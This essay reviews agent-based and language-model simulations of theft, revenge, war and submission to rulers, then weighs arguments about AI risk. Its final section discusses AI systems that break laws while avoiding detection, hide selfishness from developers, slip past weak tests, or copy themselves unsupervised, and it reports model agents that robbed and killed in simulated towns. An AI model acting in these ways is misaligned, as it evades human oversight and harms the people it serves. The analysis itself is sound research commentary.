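### Revenge

Younger (2005), in *Violence and Revenge in Egalitarian Societies*, simulated small societies without rulers. A hundred agents search a grid for five sources of food, share what they carry, mate, and die of old age after 4,000 steps at the latest. A hungry agent with no food may try to rob one that has some. Each agent has a fixed level of aggression and of fighting ability, and these decide the outcome:

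| | Thief is the better fighter | Victim is the better fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Thief is more aggressive | Victim gives up the food without a fight | Thief dies |
| Victim is more aggressive | Victim dies and thief takes the food | No theft |

Younger wrote killing into the simulation's rules, so the results can show how killing affects a population but not whether agents would learn to kill. All 20 populations survived for ten lifetimes without killing, but only nine did with it, because each death also removed a possible mate.

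Younger then added revenge. Each agent keeps a score for every agent it knows, raising it when that agent shares food and lowering it when that agent steals. After a killing, each witness from the victim's group lowers its score for the killer by 4,000 points. Agents also average their scores when they meet, which works like gossip. An agent that meets another to which it gives a negative score must try to kill it, although it gains no food from the killing. The better fighter wins.

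With revenge, seven of the 20 populations survived instead of nine, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect is clearer in a version where nobody could attack women or close family. There, revenge cut survival from 80% to 35%. Younger tried several ways of limiting the damage in that version:

| Change to the version with revenge | Populations that survived | Share of deaths that were killings |
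|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 12% |
| No revenge | 80% | 7% |
| Agents overlook small grievances | 70% | 11% |
| Agents avoid anyone with a negative score | 95% | 18% |
| Agents may not attack their own group either | 90% | 7% |
| Witnesses admire killers | 80% | 7% |

The right-hand column covers only the populations that survived, so it leaves out the most violent runs. Even so, it shows that a population can survive without being peaceful. Avoiding enemies gave the highest survival rate but also the largest share of killings. It also shortened lives, because agents that kept apart shared less food, and hunger rose from 17% to 45% of deaths.

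In this version, admiration for killers saved the society. A killing raised the killer's score with the victim's group by 4,000 points, so the witnesses had no reason to take revenge. The figures match those for the version without revenge, which suggests that admiration helped only by ending the feuds.

When agents overlooked a great deal before taking revenge, deaths could still come in a sudden burst. In one run with a very high threshold, one agent died from revenge in the first 28,000 steps, and then 22 died within 100 steps.

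### Fear of strong opponents

Reputation plays a different role in *Cooperation Via Intimidation* (Patrzyk and Takáč, 2017). Agents meet in random pairs, play a prisoner's dilemma and may then fight. The loser of a fight leaves fewer offspring but doesn't die. Agents cooperate when they rate themselves weaker than their opponent and defect when they rate themselves stronger. They also remember up to 50 agents known to have won fights and overestimate those agents' strength, so they are more likely to cooperate with known winners.

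An agent's chance of feeling stronger is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.8d))

where d is its own strength minus the strength it believes its opponent has. For two equally strong strangers, d is 0, so each feels stronger half of the time and both cooperate in 25% of games. If each has seen the other win and adds 6 points to its strength, d is −6. The chance of feeling stronger is then under 1%, and both cooperate in about 98% of games.

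The most successful agents usually fought everyone, including those who had cooperated with them, because beating weak opponents was an easy way to frighten the witnesses. In populations of 50, both sides cooperated in 70–75% of games when reputation had its strongest effect, compared with about 20% when it had none. In populations of 500, both sides cooperated in only 24% of games, and in most games the stronger agent exploited the weaker one. An agent that remembers 50 others can know nearly everyone in the small population but at most a tenth of the large one.

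Fights were rare in both the small and the large populations. A frightening reputation mainly prevented exploitation, and agents cooperated because they were intimidated.

The two simulations differ most in how agents must respond to a violent reputation. Younger's agents have to attack a known killer, even one likely to beat them, while those of Patrzyk and Takáč give way to a known winner. Knowing about an agent's past violence therefore starts feuds in Younger's simulation but prevents fights in the other. The consequences of fighting also differ. Deaths in Younger's simulation can leave too few mates, whereas Patrzyk and Takáč replace each generation with one of the same size, so their populations can't die out however much they fight.

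In a second model, Patrzyk and Takáč let agents join fights over games they only watched. "Rangers" fight defectors and "thugs" fight cooperators. Those who join the winning side lose little, because each member's loss is divided by the square of the side's size. If a lone winner loses 6 units, each of three allies loses 6/9, or about 0.67. The starlings in Turchin and Burtsev's world also fought side by side, but only to defend their own cell.

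Rangers who cooperated with everybody always lost to thugs. Rangers who defected against known defectors did better, and took over in 65% of repeated runs with 50 or 100 agents. The same rules and settings could produce either outcome, depending on which coalition first happened to grow large enough to intimidate the rest. With 500 agents, thugs always won, and nearly every game ended in mutual defection.

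### Leaders who cannot settle quarrels

A later version of the theft-and-revenge simulation divided the agents into two villages, each with a leader. Leaders order villagers to collect food for a common store, decide when to share it, and can send the men to attack the other village. When villagers could kill members of their own village, 95% of populations survived without leaders and 75% survived with them. When leaders could also start wars, only 10% survived.

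Villagers who spent part of the day working for the leader had less time to feed themselves. More of them stole, and the thefts led to revenge. The leaders could not stop this because the rules gave them no way to punish thieves or settle disputes.

When the simulation included leaders, war and killing inside villages, only two of 20 populations survived. In those two, thefts and revenge caused 29% of deaths and war about 4%. These figures understate the importance of war because they cover only the surviving populations, and because a war usually destroyed one village within a lifetime or two, after which there was nobody left to attack.

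Banning violence within villages raised survival from 10% to 90%. But wars between villages continued, and the ban did not protect the losing villages, so at most one village was left at the end of each run with the ban.

### Submitting to one ruler

Written laws did not stop agents in Emergence World from stealing and starting fires. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in the 17th century that people escape a "war of all against all" by submitting to a sovereign who protects them. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether nine agents running on GPT-3.5, an outdated OpenAI model, would do the same.

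Each agent eats one unit of food a day and can farm, trade, rob or give something away. It starts with 10 units of land, and a day's farming yields the amount of land times a random number between 0 and 1, or five units of food on average, so agents could live peacefully by farming. But in the one run that the researchers plot day by day, robberies made up over 60% of actions at first. The prompt encouraged this by describing robbery as a way to gain food and status.

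An agent that is being robbed can resist or concede. The outcome of resisting is largely chance, because even an agent two standard deviations stronger than its opponent wins only about 60% of fights. An agent that concedes permanently becomes the robber's subordinate and can expect protection against other agents. Any agents that had already submitted to it become the robber's subordinates too.

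In the plotted run, all the agents had submitted to a single ruler by day 21. The other three runs with the same settings also ended with one ruler. Across 85 runs, including those with changed settings, behaviour differed greatly before and after this point:

| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39% | 4% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31% | 1% |
| Farming | 48% | 74% |
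| Offers to trade | 13% | 23% |

The rules make a single ruler very likely. An agent that concedes becomes a subordinate, and no rule lets subordinates leave, so the number of independent agents can only fall. If robberies continue and agents occasionally concede, eight concessions will eventually leave only one of the nine agents independent. The language model affects how quickly this happens.

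The rules also explain part of the peace. Subordinates can't refuse when their superior robs them, so fewer robberies can meet resistance. One passage in the prompt, which seems to apply only in some situations, lets agents rob only those who are not subordinates. Once everyone has submitted, that would leave almost nobody to rob. Dai and colleagues describe the later society as one of mutual trade. Agents did make more trade offers after submission, but they accepted a slightly smaller share of them, down from about a third.

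Memory had the clearest effect on how long agents took to submit. Agents normally remembered their last 30 actions. When they remembered only one, submission took over 90 days on average and sometimes never happened. When Dai and colleagues erased an agent's memory each time it gained or lost the position of superior, submission took about 36 days. They had told agents to concede only after losing to the same robber many times, and an agent can't follow that instruction if it doesn't remember its losses.

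Restricting the model to its most probable words also delayed or prevented submission. At one such setting, agents only robbed and resisted. Changing the number of agents to 5 or 15, or the levels of aggressiveness given in the prompt, made little difference.

### Agents with different morals

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, gave agents different moral dispositions instead of a ruler. Their agents, which run on GPT-5-mini, live as hunter-gatherers. They can collect plants safely, hunt animals together at some risk, share food, have children, rob each other for health points, or fight, which hurts the victim without feeding the attacker. Each run starts with two agents of each type:

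- Universal agents care about everyone.
- Reciprocal agents care about those who show similar concern for others.
- Kin-focused agents care about their relatives.
- Selfish agents care only about themselves. They have children but don't look after them.

Children always inherit their parents' type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps. Several types could survive in the same run.

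| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents did well when food was plentiful, partly because universal agents helped them and they spent the surplus on their own families. They disappeared from all eight runs with scarce food or less communication. When they had little time to talk, they often avoided joint hunts because nobody had clearly agreed to take part.

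When agents couldn't see each other's types, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one and refused to help it. Universal agents never had to make this judgement, and they survived in all four runs. Four runs are too few to rank the universal and reciprocal types reliably. When food was plentiful, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal agents, so they don't do badly in every setting.

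Agents rarely killed each other, and the killings that Zhou and colleagues describe happened when food was scarce. Selfish agents attacked other selfish agents, whom they saw as dangerous rivals, and kin-focused agents attacked selfish ones before they could become a threat. This suggests that a society could become more peaceful without any agent changing its behaviour, if the agents most likely to attack or provoke attacks die out. But the table shows only how many agents survived, and a type can survive in a violent society. To test whether the mixture of types affects peace, the researchers would need to compare attacks per opportunity in populations with different mixtures.

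### Talking, and knowing when the game ends

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a game without food, land or a map. In each period, two agents choose at the same time between "attack" and "do nothing", and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The prompt ranks attacking a peaceful opponent as the best outcome, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The violence is not emergent, because war is an option built into the game and the top-ranked outcome requires an attack. The game can still show what makes agents choose war more or less often.

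Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) each played 20 games in every version:

| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents that don't know how long the game lasts | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents told that there are exactly 10 periods | 100% |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 42.5% |

Knowing when a simulation will end can undermine peace, even if the end is far away. Suppose two agents know they will interact for ten periods. In each period, an agent gets 5 for attacking a peaceful opponent, 3 if both are peaceful, 1 if both attack and 0 if only its opponent attacks. In the tenth period there is no future peace to lose, so both attack and get 1 each. In the ninth, an agent with a peaceful opponent can attack for a total of 5 + 1 = 6 over the last two periods or stay peaceful for 3 + 1 = 4, so it attacks. The same reasoning applies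 to every earlier period, so each agent ends with 10, although ten periods of peace would have given each 30.

Chupilkin found arguments of this kind in the agents' private reasoning, but the ranking in the prompt doesn't make these arguments compelling. If a lone attack were worth only 3.5, waiting in the ninth period would be better as long as the opponent waited too. The agents also didn't follow the argument all the way back to the start, since these wars began after an average of 1.7 peaceful periods.

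With three agents, there is one more player who could start a war. War broke out in 65% of two-agent games. If agents attacked independently and were no more aggressive with three players than with two, that figure would rise to about 79%. The actual increase was only slightly larger. This calculation probably overstates the effect of the extra player, because some models were much more warlike than others and each seems to have played against copies of itself. The agents' reasoning shows fear of being attacked by either of two opponents, which may explain the rest of the increase.

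Wars were less common when agents could send messages, even though almost all wars began before agents could read any. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, so they made their first choice without having heard from the other side. The averages imply that 51 of the 52 wars without messages and 33 of the 34 with them began in that first period. Reading reassuring messages therefore can't account for most of the difference. Knowing that they would be able to talk, or simply seeing communication mentioned in the prompt, must have made agents less likely to attack at the start. Games that were peaceful in the first period almost always stayed peaceful, with or without messages. War broke out later in only one of 29 such games without messages and one of 47 with them.

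## How much of the violence did the designer put there?

Chupilkin's prompt ranked an unanswered attack as the best outcome, so it is unsurprising that the agents often went to war. A sceptic can object to every simulation of violence on similar grounds, that the agents kill because the programmer made killing possible and decided what they would gain from it.

A program can only do what follows from its code, so in one sense the designer put all of the violence there. But the result can still surprise the designer, just as a mathematical proof can surprise the person who wrote down its axioms. A more useful question is which parts of a result the designer fixed, and the table compares the main studies on this point.

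| Study | Can agents choose to attack? | What an attack brings in | What it costs or risks | Peaceful options | Can agents recognise kin? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugarscape with combat | No, the rule decides | Victim's sugar, up to a cap | Nothing, because the rule skips dangerous targets | Gathering sugar, if it is worth more | Tribe only | Segregation, or one tribe wipes out the other |
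| PolyWorld | Yes | A carcass to eat | Energy | Eating food that grows | Inherited colour, use unknown | Cannibals, some fighting back |
| Turchin and Burtsev | Yes | Victim's resources | Residents may attack intruders | Eating, moving away | Yes, if markers are visible | Doves, robbers and joint defenders |
| Bejjani and colleagues | Yes | Remains that the killer can eat | A little energy and water | Foraging | Inherited colour, use unknown | Sighted agents attack in about 1.5% of steps |
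| Choi and Bowles | No, inherited traits decide | Land for offspring | Each fighter has a 14% chance of dying | Contact with tolerant outsiders | Group only | Long peaceful and warlike periods |
| Gathering (Leibo and colleagues) | Yes | Time alone with the apples | Time spent firing | Collecting apples | No | More firing when apples regrow slowly |
| Younger | No, the rule decides | Victim's food | Death or revenge | Finding and sharing food | Close family, in some versions | Fewer populations survive |
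| Masumori and Ikegami, two-agent test | Yes | Victim's energy | Nothing | None that provide energy | No | Attacks in 0–83% of trials, depending on the model |
| Moroni and colleagues | Yes | Victim's sugar | Death, if the victim has more sugar | Gathering sugar | Yes, by a number | Attacks on 1.2% of opportunities |
| Akkil and colleagues | Yes | Credits from a theft, Influence from a punch | Retaliation | Grants, blog posts, hugs | No | 0 to 5.3 violations per 100 actions |

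Agents in all of these worlds can gain something useful by attacking, so none of the worlds can show that agents would be violent for no benefit. Several designers also made attacking unusually safe. Lower risk favours fighting, as in the Hawk-Dove game, so a designer can increase violence without telling any agent to attack.

The rules alone don't determine whether agents fight, though. Under identical rules, some models in the two-agent test attacked and others never did, and Turchin and Burtsev's world produced both doves and robbers.

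### When fighting itself earns a reward

In his 2006 dissertation, *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation*, Michael Williams is unusually open about his own influence on the results. Two tribes of learning agents build towers by finding numbered bricks and stacking them in order. In early experiments, agents got no direct reward for winning a fight. The loser dropped its brick and could not act for 5, 20 or 50 seconds, depending on the version. The winner could take the brick, and its tribe faced less competition for a while. Most agents did better by fetching bricks than by risking a fight, so fights were comparatively rare.

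Williams found these results less interesting. He wanted enough fighting for some agents to specialise in attack or defence, so he gave the winner of each fight 1 point and took 1 from the loser. An agent earned 10 points for placing the right brick. He chose these values because they produced "a good mix of combat and building", and he notes that agents attack more when combat earns more relative to building.

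The extra point makes some attacks worthwhile even when the attacker has no use for the brick. An agent's strength in a fight is its combat power, which is at most 1, plus 1 if it isn't carrying anything. An empty-handed attacker at full power therefore has a strength of 2. A victim carrying a brick has at most 1 unless it is defending its own tower, so without that exception the attacker is certain to win and earn the point. The amount of fighting in the final version is largely Williams's choice. His earlier result, in which agents could rob each other but seldom did, is more informative.

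Other designers may have made similar adjustments without reporting them. Suppose 20 teams each build a world where agents can attack, but agents fight often in only five of them. If the other 15 teams change their rewards until fighting appears, or never publish, readers will see violence in nearly every published simulation and conclude that it is almost inevitable.

In the second case, the designers rewarded attacks by making them satisfy a simulated psychological need. Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, gave agents five needs: avoiding pain, energy, affiliation (belonging to a group), certainty and competence. They wrote the agents' possible plans by hand and gave successful attacks the largest competence reward. Agents whose other needs were satisfied attacked their neighbours at first, but later attacks were rare.

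The decision formula can explain both the early violence and the later calm. An agent multiplies the shortfall in each need by how much it expects a plan to satisfy that need, and adds up the results. (The full formula also includes urgency and the agent's confidence in the plan.) Suppose an agent's competence is 0.4 below its target and it has no other shortfall. It expects an attack to add 0.5 to its competence but take 0.6 from its affiliation, and it expects sharing information to add 0.2 to both:

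| Agent's shortfalls | Score for attacking | Score for sharing information |
|---|---|---|
| Competence 0.4, affiliation 0 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Competence 0.4, affiliation 0.4 | 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.04 | 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16 |

These numbers are made up to show how the formula works. At first the loss of affiliation doesn't count because the agent isn't short of affiliation. Once fighting has created a shortage, the same loss counts and the agent chooses to talk. If the designers had made an attack worth only 0.1 in competence, the attack's first score would have been 0.04 and the agent would have talked from the start.

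Volkmer and Alsabah also built much of the hostility between groups into their simulation. On a scale from −1 to 1, agents' opinions of the other group started at about −0.9 in one version and −0.5 in another, and agents lost less affiliation when they attacked an agent they disliked. Agents redirected their attacks towards the other group when it appeared, as these settings would lead us to expect. Hostility between the groups later faded, partly because agents were programmed to gradually forget their opinions of those they didn't meet.

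Friendship between enemies is better evidence of emergence in this simulation than the violence is, because the rules did not specify who would become friends. In four of the nine runs of the more hostile version, agents from different groups formed relationships, usually when a lonely agent met an outsider and nobody else was nearby.

### War as an assumption

Some models take war for granted and ask what it leads to. In 2013, Turchin and colleagues published a model of how large states spread across Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World*, describe how it works:

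1. The map consists of squares 100 km across, and each habitable square starts as an independent state.
2. States attack their neighbours at random. Larger states and those with more "ultrasocial" institutions, which help large numbers of unrelated people cooperate, are more likely to win.
3. Winners take the conquered square and may replace its institutions with their own. Military technology, which spreads from the steppes, makes this replacement more likely.
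4. States can collapse, but ultrasocial institutions make this less likely.

This model can't explain why states fight, because the program starts the wars. It can test whether war helped large states to form, because its results can be checked against historical data. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in how often different places belonged to large states. It lost its predictive power when military technology started in random places or had no effect on institutions.

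Madge and colleagues rebuilt the model and obtained similar results, but it predicted where empires formed much better than where people fought. When they compared it with other data, it matched the historical distribution of population fairly well, but not the shapes of individual states. The number of simulated attacks was a poor guide to where battles had taken place, though it did better within Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, where it typically explained 10% to 40% of the variation. Gaps in the records, which came from Wikipedia, may account for some of the mismatch elsewhere.

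Madge and colleagues also changed how states choose their targets. When states preferred weaker neighbours, the share of variation the model explained fell from 66% to 22% in the earliest period and from 49% to 26% in the latest. Large states also spread in much the same way wherever military technology started. The model's conclusion about the steppes therefore depends on states attacking without regard to their neighbours' strength, which is hard to believe of real rulers. However, Turchin and colleagues had fitted some of the model's settings to historical data using random attacks, so the version with selective attacks might do better if those settings were refitted for it.

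### Testing for artefacts

Researchers can tell a finding from an artefact of the design by removing the attack action, changing one condition at a time, running the simulation with many random seeds, and measuring how well agents could do peacefully. Bejjani and colleagues' simulation is strong on different tests from Emergence World, the town built by Akkil and colleagues.

Bejjani and colleagues switched attacks off in their experiments on long foraging trips, but those experiments used different terrain from the attack experiments, so the two can't be compared directly. A better control than removing attacks would be to keep the attack action but make it harmless. Agents would probably still use it sometimes, because their networks change randomly at every birth and they choose their actions partly by chance. If harmless attacks also settled at 1.5% of steps, the rate of real attacks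 would not be evidence that killing was useful. The experiments with weaker attacks come closest to this control. Agents attacked less often in them, which suggests that selection maintains some of the full-strength attacks.

Running Grok's town in Emergence World without the tools for punching, stealing and arson would show whether its agents would have died anyway, as GPT-5 mini's agents did. The program offers some social tools, including punching and intimidation, when they seem relevant to an agent's recent reasoning, so an agent already thinking about a quarrel may be more likely to see the option to punch. This could turn a small difference between models into a large difference in violence.

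Bejjani and colleagues changed attack strength, eyesight and map size in separate experiments. They tested other design choices, such as the mutation rate and the size of the agents' networks, only in simulations where agents could not attack. Some of these choices mattered a great deal. For example, populations with the smallest networks always died out on a map of 256 by 256 cells, but consistently learned to make long foraging trips on a map of 512 by 512. It remains unknown whether killing is as sensitive to these choices.

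Emergence World's main strength is that its four single-model towns differed only in the model, so the rules alone can't explain why Gemini's agents committed many crimes and Claude's committed none. But models differ in their training text, safety training and amount of reasoning, and this comparison can't show which of these was responsible.

Four seeds per condition are enough to detect a large difference. On each of the two largest maps, all four sighted populations attacked less often than any of the four blind ones. If sight made no difference, this would happen by chance on a given map once in 70 times. On the 256 by 256 map, the two groups' attack rates overlap.

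Four seeds give less evidence of how reliably a behaviour appears. A behaviour that arises in 47% of runs would still appear in all four about 5% of the time. Bejjani and colleagues ran 32 or 64 seeds per condition when they studied foraging trips and extinction, but not when they studied killing. The evidence on sighted agents is stronger than four seeds alone would provide, because all 16 sighted populations, across four map sizes, attacked in 1.0% to 1.6% of steps.

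Repeating a run with the same seed doesn't reliably give the same result. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences grow over many steps. Researchers can still compare averages across runs, but they can't use Feldman's method of rerunning a world that is identical until weapons appear.

The published figures for Emergence World cover only one run of each town. Violation counts from every run would show how much each town varied from one run to the next.

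Sighted agents on the 512 by 512 map spent 53% of their steps eating and only 1.5% attacking, so they clearly did not need to attack for every meal. But some of what they ate may have come from agents that others had killed. To measure how much an individual loses by being peaceful, researchers could prevent a random tenth of newborns from attacking and compare how many offspring they and the other agents leave.

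In Emergence World, whether theft is worthwhile depends on how many credits the thief could earn by spending that time on a grant proposal and on how much the thief loses if the victim retaliates. Researchers might be able to estimate both amounts from the published logs.

### Are language-model agents repeating what they have read?

Language-model agents can also bring violence into a simulation from their training text. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised the same concern about training text in response to an experiment that didn't involve violence. Agents met in random pairs and each chose a label, such as F or J. Each earned 100 points if the labels matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Populations came to agree on one label, which the experimenters described as a spontaneous social convention.

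Barrie and Törnberg first objected that the program removed the agents' other labels from their lists after a match, which made further matches on the same label more likely. Their main objection was that the models might already have learned how such games go. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory. Most models identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the label. Fewer predicted how the game would end. The agents' behaviour would look the same whether they were developing a convention or reproducing published findings about conventions.

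According to Barrie and Törnberg, this problem arguably affects every simulation in which language models reproduce a known pattern of human society. It also undermines the common practice of validating simulations by checking whether they match a theory. A match supports the theory when the simulation runs on simple hand-written rules, but if language-model agents submit to a single ruler, as Hobbes predicted, the match may only mean that his argument was in their training text.

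Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended their experiment in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. When they asked models how many players there were, the models always answered two, as the prompt implied. But advice for two players doesn't produce agreement in a population. Suppose agents A and B settle on F, while C and D settle on J. If they all keep these labels, each agent matches only one of its three possible partners and earns an average of (100 − 50 − 50)/3 = 0 points. The population agrees only if some agents adapt to partners who use the other label.

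Flint Ashery and colleagues also pointed to results that a memorised ending would not explain. Populations favoured particular labels even when individual agents had shown no preference, and small committed groups could overturn an established convention. In populations running on one Llama model, the convention sometimes changed without any committed group. The researchers accept, however, that training data can spoil other experiments. In informal tests of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, most models said they had based their choices on published research.

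Both sides can be partly right. Training may give each agent the habit of repeating a successful choice, while the interactions determine which label becomes most common and whether every agent adopts it. The same may be true of feuds in Emergence World, where the habit of retaliating could come from human writing while the course of a feud depends on who attacked whom.

But the reply is a weaker defence of studies of violence. The labels F and J mean almost nothing, so training gives agents little reason to prefer one. "Attack" and "share" have strong associations, and how often agents choose them may depend heavily on the stories in their training text. Asking a model whether it recognises the situation doesn't show whether training shaped its choices, because it can recognise a game without using what it knows about it. Studies of human participants have a similar problem. Barrie and Törnberg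 cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts.

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game, but admit this is difficult. Researchers studying violence could instead change the payoffs so that a familiar story leads to the wrong action. For example, attacks could bring in food only during a famine in one version, and only when food is plentiful in another. Agents following the story that hunger leads to violence would attack during famines in both versions, while agents responding to the payoffs would attack when it brought in food. The agents in *TerraLingua* were most aggressive when food was plentiful, so they were probably not just acting out that story, though they may have been following a different one about dominance and territory.

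## What do the simulations say about conflict between real AI systems?

Deployed AI agents don't compete for sugar or apples, so a finding from these worlds applies to them only if whatever caused the violence also acts on them. The cause was selection in the evolving worlds and an incentive to remove a rival in Gathering. Simulations with language-model agents are more directly relevant because companies also deploy the models used in the simulated towns, and the models' behaviour there might serve as a warning.

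### Selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the argument from selection, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems differ from one another, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others.
2. Natural selection therefore acts on AI systems, and competition between companies and between countries may make it a stronger influence than their designers' intentions.
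3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

The conditions in the first premise come from the biologist Richard Lewontin, and they don't require genes or living things. A company that customises an existing model or reuses its training data passes on some of that model's traits, which is enough to count as inheritance.

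Hendrycks calls an agent "selfish" if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. Lions that kill the cubs of other males are selfish in this sense, and an AI system that takes over someone's job often is too. Much of what Hendrycks predicts is therefore not violence, and the paper is more about what AI systems do to people than what they do to each other.

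One of its examples concerns strict companies that tell their agents never to break the law and lax companies that tell theirs not to get caught. The lax companies' agents can do everything the strict ones can and can also break the law, so they do better whenever an undetected offence is profitable. As an illustration with made-up numbers, if half of all agents are lax and companies make 1.2 copies of each lax agent for every copy of a strict one, the lax share rises from 50% to 55% after one round of copying and to 86% after ten.

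The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to justify applying Darwin's theory outside biology, gives the same result. If copies are exact, the average value of a trait z changes in each round by

Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w is the number of copies an agent leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. With z = 1 for lax agents and 0 for strict ones, this is 0.05/1.1, or about 4.5 percentage points.

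The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that humans owe their drive for dominance to evolution, so we have no reason to expect the same drive in AI systems, which have not been through it. The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a similar view. This is a good answer to people who assume that intelligence brings ambition with it, but a poor one to Hendrycks's claim that selection will shape AI systems from now on, whatever their origin.

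In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeding has made many dogs meek and obedient, because people often kill dogs that attack humans or prevent those dogs from breeding. A population is usually considered domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and so far humans have decided which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw.

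The Price equation applies no matter who does the selecting, so the same example can show the effect of domestication. If companies notice and withdraw a quarter of the lax agents in each round, lax agents leave an average of 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 copies for every copy a strict agent leaves. The lax share then falls to 26% after ten rounds instead of rising to 86%. The two effects balance when companies catch one lax agent in six. Whether selfish traits spread therefore depends on how large their advantage is and how often people detect them, and neither can be worked out from Lewontin's conditions alone.

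Boudry and Friederich also warn that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army may want the most lethal AI system it can get. Such a system could be very violent, but its violence would not be emergent, because people would have selected for it.

Their paper places cases of evolution along several dimensions, from typical natural selection to something closer to engineering. The evolving simulations lie near one end and AI development nearer the other:

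| | Evolving simulations | AI development, according to Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which agents multiply? | Nobody, since agents that gather enough can reproduce | Developers |
| Where do new variants come from? | Mostly small random changes | Often deliberate redesign, sometimes in large leaps |
| Where do traits come from? | One or two parents | Earlier versions, but also competitors' systems |
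| Does anyone foresee the effects of a change? | No | Designers do, in part |

The simulations support the third premise under the conditions in the middle column. Turchin and Burtsev's first agents never attacked, yet robbers evolved from them. Boudry concedes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that Darwinian selection produces selfish and aggressive creatures in a computer as reliably as in nature. But the same simulated worlds also produced doves, and the agents of Bejjani and colleagues evolved to attack less often than their random ancestors. Selection favours attacking only when it leaves more copies than the alternatives.

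These simulations offer no evidence on the second premise, that natural selection will outweigh human choices, because nobody in them chooses which agents survive. Researchers could add a breeder to Turchin and Burtsev's simulation that removes a fixed share of the agents it sees attacking, then measure how high that share must be before robbers disappear. They could then repeat the test with some attacks made harder for the breeder to see.

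The difference in inheritance also matters. Ravens could tell whom to spare because an agent inherited its marker and its habits from the same parent. If developers keep borrowing from one another, an AI system's origin will be a weaker guide to its behavior. That is a reason to doubt that AI systems would divide into families that spare their own members and rob strangers, at least by this route.

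Boudry and Friederich consider a system that knows what its developers are looking for and hides its selfishness. They argue that a system has to be selfish already to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation needs selfishness to build up over many generations without the developers ever responding effectively. The second point is stronger than the first, because a test that catches only clumsy offenders could select for agents that are harder to catch, even if those agents have no wish to deceive anyone. In the example above, companies would withdraw fewer of the lax agents whose offences happen to be hard to detect, so those agents would spread.

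Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. They accept that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money, the outcome could be as dangerous as Hendrycks fears. They call this "going feral". The evolving simulations resemble this case most closely, but their agents, with a few thousand connections each, can't plan their own evolution. Boudry and Friederich note that intelligent systems might do so instead of leaving it to blind selection.

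### Incentives and bargaining

An AI system can also have a reason to harm another even if selection never shaped it. If two systems share a limited supply of computing time and each can do more of its task with a larger share, either one would gain by shutting the other out, provided it could do so unpunished and was capable enough to notice the opportunity. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Selection pressure is one of the seven risk factors it identifies, and others include unequal information and problems of commitment and trust.

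Gathering illustrates this incentive, since its agents learned to shoot each other even though only apples earned points. Payne, who wrote about the experiment when it came out, cautioned that these agents did not fight or cooperate for human reasons. In his view, people became loyal to their own group and suspicious of outsiders because groups that held together won wars. DeepMind's agents had no such history and were only pursuing individual gain. He still expected groups of AI systems to face the same underlying problems of scarce resources, possible conflict over them, and the need to predict what others will do.

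If Payne is right, then a model like Choi and Bowles's, in which war and group loyalty evolve together, has little bearing on AI systems that never went through such a process. The results on scarcity and on agents that can remove their rivals would be more relevant.

The argument is more doubtful when people extend it to any capable system with any goal. It then relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced systems will tend to try to stay in operation and acquire resources because doing so helps with almost every goal. Boudry objects in Quillette that this idea rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. The simulations don't resolve the question. Agents in Gathering learned to remove rivals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes killed for energy, but Gemini also walked into deadly poison to complete a task.

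Another objection is that even if the incentive exists, capable agents should be able to settle rather than fight. Fighting uses up things that both sides value, so they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Fearon (1995) developed this argument for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. In an example from *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. If they fight over territory worth 100 units and each loses 10 units in the war, Strongland can expect to end up with 80 − 10 = 70 units and Weakville with 20 − 10 = 10. Any division of the territory that gives Strongland more than 70 but less than 90 units would leave both better off than fighting.

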